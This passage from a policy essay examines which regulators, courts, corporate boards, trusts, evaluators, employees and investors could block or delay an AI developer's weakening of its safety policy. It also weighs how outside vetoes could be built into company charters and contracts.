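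The AI Office can demand documents and test models. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

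Most leading developers have chosen to show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that signs must have a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When it updates the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

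The AI Office therefore gets a fuller account than the public does, but that account may arrive too late. A company could confirm a looser framework on a Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday, and send the framework to the AI Office the following Monday. The company must also give the AI Office a report on the new model by the time it puts the model on the European market, but the Code does not require the company to wait for a reply.

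If the AI Office received notice on March 2, it could ask for the developer's risk assessment that week and warn that publishing the weights might violate the AI Act. The possible fine would make a large developer take the warning seriously. Forcing the developer to stop by April 1 would be harder, because the AI Office would normally evaluate a model before the Commission requires measures against a systemic risk under the AI Act, and a month is a short time to test a model's knowledge of biology. An order to withdraw the model after its release would come too late, since people could already have copied the weights.

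The AI Office's powers also depend on a connection to Europe. Weights published openly online would reach European users, so the AI Act would probably apply to them. A developer that weakened its policy for a model it sold only in the United States might avoid the AI Office. The powers are only four months old, so nobody knows how quickly or firmly the Commission will use them.

### When a government wants weaker rules

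Giving a government these powers helps only if it wants developers to be careful, and sometimes it may want the opposite. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

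Those restrictions concerned how a customer could use Claude, while safety policies mostly concern how a developer tests and protects its models. But the case shows that officials may punish a company for keeping a limit they dislike. If the Pentagon pressed a developer to loosen its safety policy, the Commerce Department might be reluctant to object. SB 53 might not help either, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

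Courts can limit this kind of pressure, but their record in the Anthropic case is mixed. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. A company that resists may therefore win in one court and still remain designated for months under another court's ruling.

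Having several enforcers is probably a better protection. Bonta and the AI Office do not work for the president, and either could object to a weaker policy that the federal government had encouraged. Merger law has similar backup enforcers, such as Washington State, which won its own case against Kroger and Albertsons. But the states that opposed the HPE settlement could not get a remedy in time, so a second enforcer needs the power to act as well as independence from the president.

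The federal government is also trying to reduce the number of enforcers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and a December 2025 order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act would let some state attorneys general enforce federal rules, but a state's lawsuit would have to pause if the Justice Department brought its own over the same violations. A federal government that wanted weak enforcement could then sue first and settle on lenient terms. ARI's plan would leave states free to set stricter rules, which makes the plan safer if federal officials lose interest.

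A power to delay weakenings would be less dangerous if misused than a general power over safety policies. An official who wanted looser rules could decline to object, and the developer could then go ahead, as it can today, but the official could not use the delay to force a careful company to loosen its policy. An official might, however, delay a reasonable change until the company gave the government something unrelated, such as fewer restrictions on military use. A written standard and a right to quick court review would make this harder.

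The table assumes that each body received notice on March 2. The last two rows describe proposals.

| Body | Right to act against a weaker policy | Legal standard | Remedy by April 1 | Staff and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general under the framework laws | Mostly only if the developer breaks the policy in force | Required subjects, with little on strictness | Unlikely | Largely untested |
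| Delaware and California attorneys general over OpenAI | Yes, through the courts | Directors must consider only the mission on safety | Possible but difficult | Stated will; would need outside experts |
| White House and Commerce Department | None over policies; practical influence over releases | None published | Possible for a finished model | Varies with the president and his advisers |
| FTC | Yes, if the change is deceptive or unfair | Harm to consumers | Possible if the developer misleads people | Experienced lawyers; doubtful will |
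| EU AI Office | Yes, for models offered in Europe | Duty to reduce systemic risks | A warning, but probably no binding order | Powers only four months old |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act | Limited over policies; strong over models | Minimum requirements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for a dangerous model | Would depend on the administration |
| Federal regulator under ARI's plan | Yes, if the policy falls below the floor | Minimum standards that cannot reduce safety | Yes | Would need a new expert staff |

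## Boards, trustees, evaluators and other private bodies that could act

A developer's own directors could stop a weaker policy with a single vote, while most government bodies could not stop it by April 1. Suppose that on March 2 the developer gave the same notice to its directors, evaluators, employees, customers and investors. Any body that chooses the board could also forbid the new rule, but nearly everyone else could only object, publish criticism or leave.

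### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board approves every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy and must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic adopted this rule with its first policy in 2023 and kept it in the July 2026 version. The board doesn't need the trustees' agreement, so the trust can object to a change but can't forbid it directly.

Its indirect power comes from a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to go public, describes five classes of stock.

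| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

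The general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders can therefore fill those three seats without anyone else's support. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

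Suppose Anthropic were the developer in the example, and the three directors chosen by the general vote supported the new rule. All four of the trust's directors would have to vote against it to block it. If one of their seats were empty, the vote could be three to three. Under the charter in force before Anthropic went public, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The chief executive is also one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

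An empty seat is a realistic problem. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't replaced him when loops wrote on October 7.

The trust has more say over some individual models. Williams and Freund explain that both the board and the trust must approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that already posed by other companies' models. This requirement could help in April if the company tried to publish the weights of a dangerous model. But it is part of the same policy, so the board could delete it after consulting the trust, and the trust would have to replace directors to get it back.

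The trust may also have undisclosed vetoes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not made public. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

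Both accounts could be right if the vetoes cover only a few corporate decisions. The charter described by loops required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Publishing a model's weights might count as a transfer, but rewording a policy almost certainly would not.

When Anthropic filed, the trust had one vacancy and four trustees: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would probably need outside experts to judge a change in the rules on biological weapons within 30 days. The policy lets them request an outside review of the company's risk reports but doesn't give them the same right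 for a change to the policy itself.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 percent of OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

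The committee's power to halt releases would still be useful if OpenAI weakened its policy. If OpenAI dropped its rule on April 1 and planned to release a dangerous model on April 2, the committee could stop the release without restoring the old wording or showing that OpenAI had broken any rule.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, managers decide first. An internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the 2025 version, proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. The committee would therefore have to oppose a decision that Altman or his delegate had already made.

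Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but can't vote there.

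Aprill also points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. OpenAI's committee has a clearer right to stop a release than Anthropic's trust does, but outsiders can't easily tell how willing the committee is to use it.

### A developer whose owner controls the votes

SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has no comparable trust or foundation. When it went public in 2026, it sold shares with one vote each to the public, while Elon Musk and a small group of insiders kept shares with ten votes each. Musk holds about 42 percent of the rights to the company's profits but more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

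The directors could still vote against a weaker safety policy. But if Musk supported the change, a director who voted against it would need his votes to stay on the board. Musk could also stop his managers from weakening the policy, so this structure is not necessarily less safe. But the outcome depends on him, and nobody else has enough votes to overrule him.

### Whether directors can check a change they approved

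A board can check a company's managers before it votes on a change, but it is a poor check on a change it has already approved. The boards of merging companies also approve their mergers, and that approval does not replace review by the FTC or the DOJ.

After the vote, directors have to defend what they did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and a member of its board publicly defended the change, saying the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Directors who have just heard the arguments and voted yes might still change their minds during a waiting period, but they would usually need new evidence to do so.

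Notice would be more useful if it went out before the board voted, because the directors could spend the 30-day waiting period hearing from evaluators and staff before deciding. If notice went out after the vote, the usefulness of the waiting period would depend more on someone who could overrule the board or replace its members.

A board can act, and its directors can be replaced, in much less than 30 days. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, none of whom had the board's formal power, he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the firing, not concerns about safety.

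Anthropic's trust could probably act quickly too, since it holds the only share that votes for its directors. But it would be removing people it had chosen, some perhaps only recently. If all four had voted for the new rule, the trust would have to replace or persuade all of them by April 1. Zinner notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust took months to fill one vacancy in 2026, so finding four suitable people in 30 days would be difficult unless it kept a list of candidates ready.

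Some directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of its business, so they would be voting on their own seats if the foundation considered removing the business's directors. The safety committee could act faster, because it could halt a release without replacing anyone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators may notice a weakened policy before anyone else outside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

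The next month OpenAI announced a similar plan in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models and their risks, each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could use up a 30-day waiting period.

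Neither company has announced that these evaluators can approve or reject policy changes. The comparison with bank examiners overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR's staff can tell Anthropic and the public that a new rule is dangerous, but Anthropic can adopt it anyway.

A board would still find it harder to dismiss criticism from evaluators with good access than from people who had read only a press release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, examined part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

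Anthropic's policy has a separate process for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the reviewers' deadlines show how short 30 days is. Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If the board received a report on March 2, the reviewers might not receive it until March 9, and their comments would be due on April 8, a week after the new policy took effect. Anthropic says it may later require the full review to finish before the board and trust do theirs, which would also be a suitable order for reviewing a policy change.

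Evaluators need money that doesn't come from the company they are judging. Anthropic's policy says a reviewer's revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and that a reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has the money to keep operating if publishing a report loses it some access. But it now has people inside two leading developers and several other large projects, and reading a new policy closely in 30 days would take staff away from other work.

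### Employees

Employees can learn that a safety policy will be weakened before evaluators do, because some employees help write the changes. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with most of the rest. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

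Anthropic's policy also lets staff report possible violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to these rules that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. But the reporting system covers breaches of the policy, so if the board properly approved a weaker policy after consulting the trust, there would be no breach to report. Anthropic updates the board on these reports quarterly, so a report filed on March 3 might not reach the directors before April 1 unless the company confirmed a violation that posed a serious safety risk.

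SB 53 has a similar gap, because its whistleblower protections might not cover someone who reveals only that their company plans to loosen its safety policy.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that employees who speak up may risk their jobs. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

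The public can't yet tell which account is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher could mishandle them. But the three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whatever the reason for the firings, embedded evaluators will lose some of their best information if employees become afraid to talk to them.

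Employees have more power when they act together. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in four days, although only one of those who signed their letter, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a vote on the board. They risked their jobs to restore a chief executive, and many of them might not do the same over a clause about model weights. A threat to resign works best when the developer can't replace the people threatening to leave. As AI takes over more of a company's research, staff may lose some of that leverage.

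Anthropic's employees will also have Class E votes, which cover only limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So the employees may be able to protect the trust by refusing to join the founders, even though they have no vote on the safety policy.

### Customers and investors

A customer could threaten to take its business elsewhere, and a large one might get the developer's attention within 30 days. Its threat would be stronger if its contract required notice of a weakened safety policy or let it cancel without a penalty. Most customers accept the developer's standard terms, so only the biggest could realistically ask for this. Customers also normally bargain over risks to themselves, so a bank that uses an AI model to review loans may have little reason to use its leverage to prevent biological weapons.

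Anthropic's suppliers have more at stake. Amazon held 14.6 percent of its stock and Google held 13.4 percent after the public offering, not counting the extra shares the banks running the sale could buy. Their Class N shares can't vote on general matters. But Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google, for example, still offers up to $10 billion, subject to conditions.

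In principle, a contract like this could make funding depend on the developer's safety policy, much as lenders often forbid a borrower to sell major assets without their consent. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers also make money when Anthropic trains and sells more models, so they might prefer a looser policy.

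Public shareholders can vote, but the founders hold enough votes to outvote them. The company warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can sell their shares, but this only transfers the shares to another owner.

Shareholders can also sue, but probably not in time. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Shareholders in a listed company can sue to enforce this duty if together they own 2 percent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, $2 million worth was about 22,500 shares, which a large fund could hold.

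Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. The directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment could approve their decision. A board that had read the arguments for publishing the weights could probably meet that test. Shareholders could also sue for securities fraud if the company had misled them about its safety practices, but those cases usually seek money after the share price has fallen.

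### Rival developers

A rival could keep its own stricter rule and advertise the difference. It might win over some cautious customers, but it could not stop the other company from publishing its weights.

A rival might instead respond to the notice by loosening its own policy. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models until they are as safe as its competitors', but only when it has strong evidence that *all* the competitors developing such models have strong protections. If one of them announced a weaker rule on March 2, Anthropic might no longer have that evidence. Publishing the notice could therefore weaken other companies' commitments before the announced change took effect.

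Rivals could have more influence by acting together. They might all promise to keep a particular safeguard, or refuse to work with any developer that dropped it. But competitors that agree to limit what they sell, or to shut out another company, may be breaking antitrust law even if their purpose is good.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements in support of slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

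Similar public statements don't prove that companies made an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. But a lawyer who saw the case would probably tell a developer not to phone its competitors about another company's safety policy. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If that guidance were clear, rivals might use a 30-day waiting period to discuss a safeguard, rather than spend nearly all of it getting legal advice.

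### How a company could give an outsider a veto

A company could give an outside body the right to block a weaker safety policy by writing that right into its charter, a contract, or a formal promise to a regulator.

Anthropic's trust shows how a charter could let a private body block the weakening of a safety policy. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company took the ordinary form of a public benefit corporation and added a special class of shares for the trust. Those shares let the trust elect directors, but a charter can attach other rights to a share. Anthropic could amend its charter so that no weakening of its safety policy took effect without the trust's consent. If the board ignored this requirement, the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction. It would only have to show that the company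 had skipped a required step, which is much easier than proving that a new safety rule is dangerous.

The company could also sign a contract promising an evaluator, such as METR, that it would not use a weaker rule until the evaluator agreed or 90 days had passed. Merging companies make similar promises in timing agreements. But METR would lose no money if the company broke its word, so a court that awarded only damages might give it almost nothing. The contract would have to say clearly that METR could ask a judge to stop the change.

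OpenAI has already made promises to regulators in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It could add a promise not to weaken its Preparedness Framework without their approval, which the states could then enforce in court.

| Where the veto comes from | Who could enforce it | How the company could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The holder of the special share | Amend the charter, with the holder's consent if the charter requires it |
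| Contract | The other party | Renegotiate, let the contract expire, or break it and pay |
| Promise to a regulator | The regulator | Persuade the regulator to change or drop it |

A charter is usually the hardest of these to change, though that depends on its terms. The version of Anthropic's charter that loops describes let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But a large majority of investors could also end the trust, according to a Harvard paper that Gioino (2026) reported on in June in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

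By October 2026, Anthropic had dropped one consent right from its charter. According to loops, earlier versions required approval of matters listed in a private agreement by either 61 percent of the directors or a director chosen by certain investors. The investors may still have similar rights in a contract that Anthropic hasn't published.

Contracts are weaker because the parties can change them in private, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may find it hard to refuse a change. A promise to a regulator lasts only as long as the regulator wants to keep it in place. Gioino's article raises the possibility of OpenAI asking the attorneys general to modify their agreement with the company. New officials may also release a company from its obligations, as the FTC did when it set aside its order against Rytr after only a year.

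Without further protection, a company could get around any of these vetoes by removing the veto one day and weakening the policy the next. The company could make a veto harder to remove by applying the same waiting period to its removal. If Anthropic had to give 90 days' notice before ending the trust's consent right, the trust would keep that right during the 90 days and could use it.

### The danger of freezing bad rules

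A veto could also stop a company from fixing a rule that doesn't work. Since rewriting its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice, in April and July, because readers and staff kept finding problems with it. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If an outside body had blocked the July revision, Anthropic might have spent months testing its models against a definition its experts no longer trusted.

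A trustee with a veto would also have lopsided incentives. If the trustee approved a change and a disaster followed, everyone would know who had approved it, but few people outside the company would notice if keeping the old rule wasted six months of research. A cautious trustee would therefore tend to refuse changes, even ones that made the model safer overall. Developers might respond by making fewer promises, or by keeping them so vague that no later change counted as a weakening.

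A company could reduce these problems by limiting the veto to changes that remove or loosen a commitment. Corrections and stronger safeguards could then take effect at once, as they do under the NRC's rule for nuclear plants. But the two kinds of change can be hard to separate. For example, the July revision clarified that Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed merely because AI tools were keeping progress from slowing down. The company considers this closer to what the threshold was meant to cover, while a critic could say it makes the threshold harder to reach.

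The veto could also be temporary. An outside body could delay a change that weakens the policy for 90 days, but to block it after that, it would have to convince an arbitrator that the change was unsafe. This would resemble American merger law, under which an agency can investigate for months but needs a judge to stop the deal. The arbitrator would need a written standard, such as whether the new policy leaves the public at least as safe as the old one, and enough technical help to apply it.

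The company would also have to decide in advance what happens if the outside body doesn't answer. If silence meant refusal, an empty seat or a two–two split among Anthropic's four trustees could block any change to the policy. But a developer could weaken its policy whenever the trustees were too busy or too divided to object if silence meant approval. HSR waiting periods end in approval by default, which works reasonably well because two agencies have full-time staff reading every filing. A trust whose members mostly work elsewhere would need its own staff before the same default was safe.
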